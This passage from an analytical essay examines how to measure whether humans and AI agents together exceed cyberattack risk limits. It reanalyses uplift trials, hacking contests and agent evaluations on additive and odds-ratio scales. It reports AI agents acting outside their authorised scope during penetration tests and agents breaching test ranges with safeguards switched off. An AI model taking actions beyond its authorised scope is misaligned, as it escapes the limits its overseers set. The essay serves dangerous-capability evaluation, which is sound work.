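| Basis for the figure | Compromises in 1,000 attempts | Limit reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed team | 600 | Yes |
| Adding the separate effects | 450 | No |
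| Multiplying the separate odds ratios | 671 | Yes |

The team is over the limit of 500 even though its odds-ratio interaction is negative. The negative sign means only that the team fell short of 671. A developer who reported "no synergy between operators and our agent" would be telling the truth on the odds-ratio scale while breaking its promise.

A positive interaction doesn't show whether a team exceeds the limit either. A team that succeeded in 48% of attempts would have a positive additive interaction of 3 points but stay under the limit, with 480 compromises. Whether the team exceeds the limit depends only on p11, its own success rate.

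This makes estimation easier, because it requires only the team's success rate and not an interaction among the rates of all four arms. With 200 attempts, the 95% interval for the team's rate runs from about 53% to 67%, or 530 to 670 compromises, which is entirely over the limit. With 20 attempts, it runs from about 39% to 81%, and a cautious developer would have to assume that the limit might be broken.

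Interaction becomes important when nobody has tested the human and AI together. A developer with only the first three arms has to predict p11, and the prediction depends on the scale. The forecast is 450 if the risk differences add up, which would allow the agent's release, and 671 if the odds ratios multiply, which would not. The sensible response is to run the fourth arm. If that is impossible, a forecast that is below the limit under some assumptions and above it under others isn't a reason to call the agent safe.

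Interaction also matters if the limit applies to the harm that the agent *adds*. Skilled operators would have made 200 of the 600 compromises anyway, so the agent adds 400, which is the 250 it would add for unskilled operators plus the 150 of additive interaction. The developer has to count all 400, because the skilled operators already exist and the interaction occurs only if the developer gives them the agent. As with asbestos and smoking, the same 150 would also count towards the harm from training more operators, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

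Another weakness of limits on added harm is that the baseline can move. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues of a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large change in absolute capability. Suppose a developer compares each new agent with its predecessor and acts only on gains of 10 points or more. Four agents in a row could each raise skilled operators' success rate by 9 points, taking it from 20% to 56%. The developer would flag none of them, although the fourth would take attackers past 500 compromises in 1,000 attempts. An absolute limit avoids this problem because it needs no baseline. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 also avoids it, by fixing the baseline, but that baseline is becoming outdated.

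### Carrying a result to real targets

So far the test system has stood in for the real ones. This is where ratios have their strongest argument, because real targets may be much harder. Suppose that skilled operators without the agent succeed in 20% of attempts on the test system but only 1% against the systems a developer is worried about. The developer knows that the agent raised the 20% to 60% and wants to know what it would do to the 1%. The answer depends on which measure stays the same:

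| Constant measure | Real baseline of 1% | Real baseline of 10% | Real baseline of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (40 points) | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| Risk ratio (3) | 3% | 30% | 120% |
| Odds ratio (6) | 5.7% | 40% | 80% |

At a baseline of 1%, the forecasts for 1,000 attempts are 410, 30 and 57 compromises. The first is very hard to believe, because defences that stop skilled operators 99 times in 100 would have to stop the same operators only 59 times in 100 when they have an agent. The forecast from independent action is even harder to believe. The agent halved the failure rate on the test system, and halving it here gives a success rate of 50.5%, or 505 compromises.

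Both ratios avoid this by assuming that whatever makes a target hard for operators also makes it hard for operators with agents. That seems a better starting point, but it could be wrong. If people fail to hack real networks mainly because searching them is long and tedious, an agent that doesn't tire might lose much less of its advantage there than the ratios imply.

Sampling error matters much less here than the choice of which measure to hold constant. With 200 attempts per arm, the 95% intervals for these forecasts are about 32% to 50% with a constant risk difference, 2.2% to 4.0% with a constant risk ratio and 3.7% to 8.7% with a constant odds ratio. A larger trial on the same system would narrow each interval but would not help choose among the three assumptions.

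A second trial on harder targets would help more. If skilled operators alone succeeded in 5% of attempts there, the team would succeed in 45% if the risk difference stayed constant, 15% if the risk ratio did, and 24% if the odds ratio did. A modest trial could rule out 45%, but separating 15% from 24% would take more attempts because the 5% is also uncertain. Using harder targets would also reduce the extrapolation needed to reach real ones.

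### Modelling on one scale and deciding on another

These arguments suggest a compromise. An analyst can estimate the agent's effect on whichever scale seems most likely to stay constant, apply it to the baseline for real targets, convert the result into a success rate, and multiply by the number of attempts and the loss per success. The developer then compares this expected loss, rather than the effect estimate, with the threshold. For example, if the odds ratio of 6 holds at a baseline of 1%, 1,000 attempts produce about 57 successes.

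The compromise is sound because the two scales serve different purposes. A measure can be useful for forecasting even if nobody wants to limit it. The compromise also resolves much of the two analysts' disagreement, since the second can keep the logistic regression and the first can have the answer in percentage points.

The choice of modelling scale can change whether an agent is forecast to stay under a risk limit. If the limit is 50 compromises in 1,000 attempts, assuming a constant risk ratio gives a forecast of 30, which is under the limit, while assuming a constant odds ratio gives 57, which is over it. There is little evidence that odds ratios stay constant, even in medicine. An analyst should therefore make the forecast on every scale that seems plausible and show the developer all the results. If they fall on both sides of the limit, the developer doesn't yet know whether the agent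 is under it.

The forecast also depends on the real baseline, which is poorly known. Murray and colleagues found little public data on how often attacks succeed, because attackers mainly reveal their successes and victims often reveal nothing. If the baseline is 2% instead of 1%, a constant odds ratio of 6 gives 109 compromises instead of 57. An error of one percentage point nearly doubles the forecast, though it would hardly matter on the test system.

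An average baseline success rate may not be enough to apply an odds ratio correctly. An average of 1% could mean that attempts succeed 1% of the time on every target, or that they succeed 10% of the time on a tenth of targets and never on the rest. In the first case, an odds ratio of 6 raises the overall rate to 5.7%. In the second, it raises the rate on the weak targets to 40% and leaves the others at zero, so the overall rate is 4%. The analyst therefore has to apply the odds ratio to each type of target before averaging the success rates. With a constant risk ratio of 3, the order makes no difference, and the overall rate is 3% in both cases.

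### What "4.16 times more accurate" leaves out

Published results do not always include the numbers this procedure needs. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little biology experience on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several language models, and others had only the internet. In the headline result, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

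Zhang and colleagues label the interval as an odds ratio interval and report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. That is a risk ratio of roughly 3.5 and a gain of about 12 percentage points. If novices had been 4.16 times as accurate, they would have got about 21% right. The discrepancy is modest because accuracy was low in both groups. In the running example, describing the odds ratio as "times as accurate" would make a threefold improvement look sixfold.

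Even a correct ratio would hide how well people did, which varied widely between problem sets:

| Problem set | Internet only | With models | Gain in points | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

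The largest ratio belongs to the virology test, where people with models still scored under 28%. The coding task has a smaller ratio but a gain nearly three times as large. If the threshold were a score of 50%, the coding task would cross it because of the models, and Long-Form Virology would cross it with or without them. (Everyone working on that last set received the key scientific paper, which probably left the models less to contribute.)

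The headline ratio also leaves out how well the models did alone. On a test of laboratory methods in molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

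An attacker can work with a model or let it work alone, so a developer applying an absolute threshold should use whichever score is higher for each kind of task, the model's alone or that of people working with it. On LAB-Bench, anyone who tested only people with models would conclude that a 50% threshold had not been reached, although the best model had already passed it on its own.

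## What human-agent hacking trials show on each scale

Of the trials published so far, the one by Yu and colleagues comes closest to measuring synergy. It compared people with a language model, people without one and the model alone on the same network, with eight hours each. On the internal network, 3 of the 20 testers without the model obtained a finding, compared with 13 of the 20 with it. The model alone was run once and obtained none.

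| Measure | Effect of access to the model | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 50 points | 24 to 76 |
| Risk ratio | 4.3 | 1.5 to 13 |
| Odds ratio | 10.5 | 2.3 to 49 |

The intervals are wide and don't account for the pairing of testers by experience, but all three exclude "no effect". They measure how much the model helped people. To tell whether people and the model did better together than their separate contributions predict, we also need the model's true success rate when working alone and the reference rate, p00. The trial measured the model's solo success rate once and did not measure p00.

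### How good could the model be alone?

If the reference arm contains no attacker, p00 is zero. The team succeeded 65% of the time and the testers alone 15%, a difference of 50 points, so additive interaction is positive only if the model alone would succeed less than 50% of the time. The table shows the limits for other comparisons and the effect of a reference arm with a scanner that sometimes works.

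| Reference rate | Additive | Independent action | Best member | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 50% | below 59% | below 65% | never positive |
| 1% | below 51% | below 59% | below 65% | below 10% |
| 5% | below 55% | below 61% | below 65% | below 36% |

*The model's success rate alone must fall in the range shown for synergy to be positive.*

One failed run can't show that the model is below any of these limits, except perhaps the most generous, and even there it is weak evidence. A model that breaks in 50% of the time fails half its runs, and one that breaks in 65% of the time fails 35% of them.

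Five failures in a row would have made a true success rate of 50% or more unlikely, since at such a rate they would happen at most 3% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in the human results takes more runs. The gap between the two groups of testers could be as small as 24 points, and ruling out a success rate above 24% takes about 11 straight failures. Yu and colleagues estimate that the model added about 5% to what they paid participants, or roughly $7.50 per tester. If an autonomous run costs about the same, ten more would have cost half of one tester's fee.

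The odds-ratio column is much less stable than the others. Raising the reference rate from 1% to 5% moves the odds-ratio limit from 10% to 36%, but moves the additive limit by only 4 points. A researcher reporting multiplicative synergy from a trial like this would need to know how often a scanner alone breaks into the internal network, and measuring that rate may take hundreds of runs.

### Four outcomes from the same eight hours

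Yu and colleagues recorded other outcomes too. Treating the single autonomous run as if it gave the model's true result, and setting the reference to zero, additive interaction can be calculated for each:

| Outcome | Testers alone | Testers with model | Model alone | Additive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding on the internal network | 15% | 65% | 0% | +50 points |
| Foothold in the outer zone | 100% | 100% | 100% | −100 points |
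| Any action outside the authorised scope | 10% | 75% | 100% | −35 points |
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 | −36.8 score points |

Only the first row is positive. The second row is −100 because each attempt allowed only one success, which either partner could already achieve alone. The last row is negative because the model alone found 22 weaknesses without leaving the outer zone. An analyst could therefore report strong synergy or none depending on what they count, even before choosing between an additive and a multiplicative measure.

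Internal access is probably the better outcome for judging danger, since an intruder who stays in the outer zone has reached less of the company. But a single autonomous run is least informative on this outcome, because the result could only be 0% or 100%.

The trial's logs contain some evidence of how the testers affected the results, which the success rates alone cannot show. All 20 assisted testers began by handing the whole task to the model. They then intervened 1,131 times in total, and the model changed or widened its line of attack after about a third of those interventions. One tester rejected the model's assessment that it had run out of options and later reached the internal network, while another accepted a similar assessment and stopped. A third moved the model off a target where it had stalled, whereas the autonomous run kept working on that target until it ended.

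These are selected cases, but they suggest that people helped mostly by deciding where the model should spend its time. If so, this is another reason to run the model several times from scratch, since each new run can start in a different direction and several runs might provide some of the same benefit.

The logs also show that 12 of the 13 assisted testers behind the 65% got inside through the same entry point. Two of the three successful unassisted testers took a route that worked for none of the assisted ones. On a network without that common entry point, the assisted testers might have done far worse. The trial had only one network, so the intervals above reflect differences between testers but not between networks.

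### Gains without starting points

RAND's trial for AISI has the four combinations of skill and AI access that Yu and colleagues' trial lacks. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026, using chatbots instead of an agent.

On the easiest attack chain, completion rates rose by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, giving an additive interaction of −13 points. RAND's summary gives these gains but not the baseline completion rates, which the odds ratios depend on, so the baselines below are hypothetical.

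| Novices, without and with AI | Technical participants, without and with AI | Odds ratios | Odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 58% | 90% → 95% | 2.1 and 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 5% → 23% | 20% → 25% | 5.7 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 40% → 58% | 94% → 99% | 2.1 and 6.3 | 3.1 |

All three rows have the same gains in percentage points, but on the odds-ratio scale AI helps both groups equally in the top row, novices much more in the middle row, and technical participants more in the bottom row. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain among novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers. If the difference in gains is real, the gap did narrow in percentage points, but we can't determine from the two published gains alone whether it narrowed in odds.

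The difference may well be due to chance, since most of the uplift estimates for whole chains were not significant and a difference between two uplifts is harder to estimate than either one. If the 157 participants had been split evenly among the four groups, about 39 in each, with the completion rates in the top row, the 95% interval for the additive interaction would run from about −38 to +12 points.

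Two other results help to interpret the −13. AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues describe as "onboarding" rather than better execution throughout. Technical participants presumably needed less help getting started, so some of the negative interaction may reflect AI help that duplicated skills they already had. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured chatbots with safeguards on, so success rates from tests with safeguards off don't belong in the same calculation.

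On the two harder chains, almost nobody finished with or without AI. Subtracting rates near zero gives an interaction near zero, but this is weak evidence about whether skill and AI reinforce each other. Suppose AI multiplied the odds of completing a chain by 6, from a starting rate of 0.1%. The new rate would be 0.6%, and a group of 39 people would average about a quarter of a completion, so the trial could not have detected even an effect that large.

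### A lead that peaks at medium difficulty

The largest dataset comes from NeuroGrid, the contest between 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted ones. The training company Hack The Box held it over three days in November 2025, with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives success rates for solving at least one challenge and for the two easiest levels, but only averaged ratios for the two hardest.

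| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Easy challenges | 19.1% | 42.6% | 23.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Easy challenges | 5.9% | 20.1% | 14.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| At least one of 36 solved | 46.0% | 72.5% | 26.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

AI-assisted teams' lead in percentage points was 9 points larger on Very Easy challenges than on Easy ones, but both ratios were higher on Easy challenges. Chance could explain the difference between the odds ratios, which were 3.1 on Very Easy challenges and 4.0 on Easy ones. Averaging over challenges of unequal difficulty also pulls odds ratios towards 1.

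Hack The Box emphasises a different pattern, the "Difficulty Paradox". AI-assisted teams solved Very Easy challenges at 2.40 times the human-only rate, Medium ones at 3.89 times and Hard ones at 2.97 times. (The 2.40 differs from the 2.2 in the table because Hack The Box averages the ratios for individual challenges.) It concludes that the advantage of AI peaks at medium difficulty and is limited on harder challenges.

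If AI help added a fixed amount to the log-odds on every challenge, some of this pattern would appear automatically. Here is what multiplying the odds by 4 does at different human success rates:

| Human-only rate | AI-assisted rate | Gain in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.6 |
| 19.1% | 48.6% | 29.5 | 2.5 |
| 5.9% | 20.1% | 14.2 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 | 4.0 |

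Under a constant shift, the risk ratio rises as challenges get harder, because the ceiling on success rates matters less, and levels off just below 4. This matches the observed rise from Very Easy to Medium quite well, and a ratio of 3.89 is about what a constant shift would produce if roughly 1% of human teams solved a typical Medium challenge. The rise is therefore weak evidence that medium difficulty is special. Only the fall on Hard challenges, which a constant shift does not predict, needs another explanation.

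The lower ratio on Hard challenges may reflect a real limit on what the AI of 2025 could do, or it may come from just three challenges. The AI-assisted teams failed to solve three of the 36, while the best human team solved them all, so each of the three counts as a ratio of zero in the average. If all three were Hard, and nine challenges were Hard, as an even split over four levels would give, the other six Hard challenges would average about 4.5. Without the three failures, the average ratio would then rise at each level from Very Easy to Hard.

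It is also not very surprising that no AI-assisted team solves a challenge when few teams of any kind do. If two of the 958 human teams solved a challenge and AI multiplied the odds of success by 4, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that none of the 120 AI-assisted teams would solve it.

The same arithmetic applies to the ratio's fall from 3.2 across all teams to 1.69 in the top 5%. If the top human teams solved 46% of the challenges, a constant odds ratio of 4 would give a risk ratio of 1.69. The matching AI-assisted teams would then have solved 77%, a gain of 31 points, larger than the average gain across all teams. Hack The Box concludes that at the elite level AI makes teams much faster but "Not Much More Capable". A ratio of 1.69 can't support that conclusion without the elite teams' solve rates. Ranking teams by their final results also sorts them by the outcome the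 comparison is supposed to explain.

The size of the reported gain depends on which teams are counted. Hack The Box reports a 70% higher solve rate for human-AI teams than for human-only teams, 27% against 16%, and these figures cover only teams that completed at least one challenge, according to its front page. Its press release, however, attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams". If the front page is right, including the teams that solved nothing would lower the rates to about 20% and 7% and raise the ratio from 1.7 to 2.7. A larger share of the human-only teams solved nothing, so excluding such teams raises the human-only rate more.

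Recalculating the results does not remove other reasons for caution. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, and Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, which its report recommends companies spend more on. Accounts of speed also conflict. The report states that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved anything, while Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower.

NeuroGrid has no agent-only arm, so it can't show synergy on any scale. People supervised the AI-assisted teams' agents, but the report doesn't separate the people's contribution from the agents'. With a zero reference, additive interaction would be positive on Very Easy challenges only if the agents alone solved fewer than 23.5% of them, and on Easy challenges only if they solved fewer than 14.2%. The corresponding limits for exceeding independent action are 29% and 15%. If the agents did nearly all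 the work, their solve rates without people would be above all four limits.

### When the two arms have different agents

A contest at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, included agents working alone and people working with AI, but no group of people known to be working without it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 contestants, all of whom had access to an AI assistant. The contest lasted 24 hours and had 17 new challenges worth a total of 7,700 points. Tang and colleagues ran four agent frameworks on the same challenges, each with three models, for 12 configurations. The best configuration scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

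At first sight, this determines the sign of additive interaction for most teams, even without the missing arms. A team's additive interaction is its score minus the agent's score, minus the difference between the people's score alone and the reference arm's score. If the people alone would do no worse than the reference arm, a team that scores below the agent must have negative interaction.

The argument fails here because the arms used different AI systems. Contestants typed requests to a chat assistant, whereas the agents planned and ran their own steps. The 4,900 was also the best of 12 results, and nobody could have known beforehand which configuration would score highest. The comparison shows that an agent working alone could beat most people with an assistant, but not that people made the agent worse, because they never had that agent. Yu and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using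 the same model and software with and without people.

Tang and colleagues attribute many of the teams' failures to poor prompting and missing context, not to the model's reasoning. They also found that skill at using AI partly made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Contestants with little hacking knowledge but much AI experience got competitive scores, while those with intermediate knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. This finding is tentative because the 41 people were divided into several groups. If it is right, a trial that treats "skill" as one factor combines two skills that may interact with the agent differently, and the sign of the interaction could depend on which skill the recruiters selected for.

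Some challenges were hard for people but easy for agents, and others were the reverse, which raises the expected success rate of a human-agent pair working separately. Tang and colleagues recommend letting an agent run on its own with occasional human guidance, but the contest did not test this.

Another study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), tested people alone and agents alone, but no human-agent teams. Ten professionals and eight agent configurations worked on a university network of about 8,000 machines, and the study compared up to ten hours of each one's work. The best agent scored 95.2 points. One professional scored higher, with 111.4, and the ten professionals averaged 61.2.

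All ten professionals found at least one critical weakness, so a team could not improve on them if the measure were whether a critical weakness was found. Counting weaknesses leaves much more room for improvement. The professionals reported 69 valid findings, 49 of them distinct, and apart from two common ones, most were found by only one or two people. With so little overlap, two people working separately would find nearly the sum of what each finds alone. That sum is therefore a natural prediction for partners who do not cooperate, and justifying it requires no argument about public health or policy.

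The study also shows how much an agent-only result depends on the software around the model. Two of the agents refused the task, but the best agent and a related configuration used the same models and never refused. A researcher using these models could therefore have reported an agent-only result of zero or one near the top of the table. If the agent-only result were zero, almost any successful team would appear to have synergy.

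The arms available are as follows:

| Trial | Neither skill nor AI | Operator only | AI only, or AI with a novice | Operator with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | None | 20 testers | 1 run | 20 testers |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices | Technical participants | Novices with chatbots | Technical participants with chatbots |
| Hack The Box | None | 958 teams | None | 120 teams |
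| Tang and colleagues | None | None | 12 configurations | 41 contestants |
| Lin and colleagues | None | 10 professionals | 8 configurations | None |

Only RAND's trial fills every column, but people using the chatbots it tested almost never completed the harder chains. Combining columns from different trials would not help, because the targets, time limits and AI systems all differ.

### When the agent no longer needs a partner

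Running the missing trial arms has become harder because agents now solve many of the tests by themselves. RAND's challenges went from too hard to too easy within months. In the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code agent solved all of them for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge.

An agent that solves every challenge may still fail some attempts, but suppose its success rate alone is 100%. Additive interaction is then at most p00 − p10, its value when the team also succeeds every time. In the running example, that is 5 − 20 = −15 points. A more skilled operator lowers this maximum, because more of the operator's ability is redundant. The best-member comparison and independent action give at most zero, and the odds-ratio interaction is undefined because the agent's odds of success are infinite.

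The problem begins well before 100%. In the table below, the reference rate stays at 5% and the operator rate at 20%, as in the running example, and only the agent's rate changes.

| Agent alone | Largest possible additive interaction | Team rate needed for positive odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +55 points | above 67.1% |
| 60% | +25 points | above 87.7% |
| 85% | 0 | above 96.4% |
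| 95% | −10 points | above 98.9% |
| 100% | −15 points | undefined |

Once the agent succeeds 85% of the time, no team can show positive additive interaction. Positive interaction is still possible on the odds ratio scale, but to detect it, researchers would have to distinguish a team that fails 3% of the time from one that fails 4%, which takes thousands of attempts.

The newest results are at this end of the table. The two OpenAI models that solved AISI's hardest range did so in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 95% interval, that implies a true success rate of at least about 74%, so a human partner could raise it by at most about 26 percentage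 points.

People might still help such an agent on a real network. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the range, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Defenders would lower the agent's success rate, leaving room for a human partner to raise it, but the result would also depend on the defenders' skill.

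A time limit would also make room for a positive additive interaction. Thesis9 gives GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, so a five-hour limit would have changed its record from 12 out of 12 to 0 out of 12. If operators alone also never got in within five hours, but teams did 30% of the time, the additive interaction would be +30 percentage points with the limit and at most zero without it. Researchers could get almost any answer by choosing the limit after seeing the agent's times, so they would need to set it in advance, preferably based on how long a real intruder could expect to go unnoticed.

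RAND's retest also has a problem with the independence of attempts. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target system. An operator or team that inherits this progress would look more capable than it is, so each attempt needs a fresh copy of the target.

Some tests still have room. The AI security company Irregular uses a suite called FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two OpenAI models that got opposite results on the institute's range:

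| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 10.5 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 3.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |

The newer model's advantage varies from row to row on both scales. If success depended only on skill minus difficulty, the odds ratios would be similar in every row, but one is 2.4 and another is 10.5. Chance may explain part of this variation. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for the models.

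These success rates are useful for measuring synergy because they lie between 0% and 100%. On the institute's single range, changing the model moved the success rate from 0% to 100%. The rate on a suite of different targets changes more gradually, because some targets are easier to hack than others. GPT-6 Astra's 30% success rate on Medium challenges happens to equal the agent's rate in the running example, so a human-AI team on those challenges could show positive or negative interaction on either scale. Newer models may soon succeed too often for both to remain possible.

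The Elite challenges would allow a simpler test, because neither model solved any. If skilled operators working alone also never solved one, each team success would count as additive synergy and would be hard to explain without some contribution from both partners. The odds ratios would be undefined, but that would hardly matter, because both scales are meant to detect successes of this kind.
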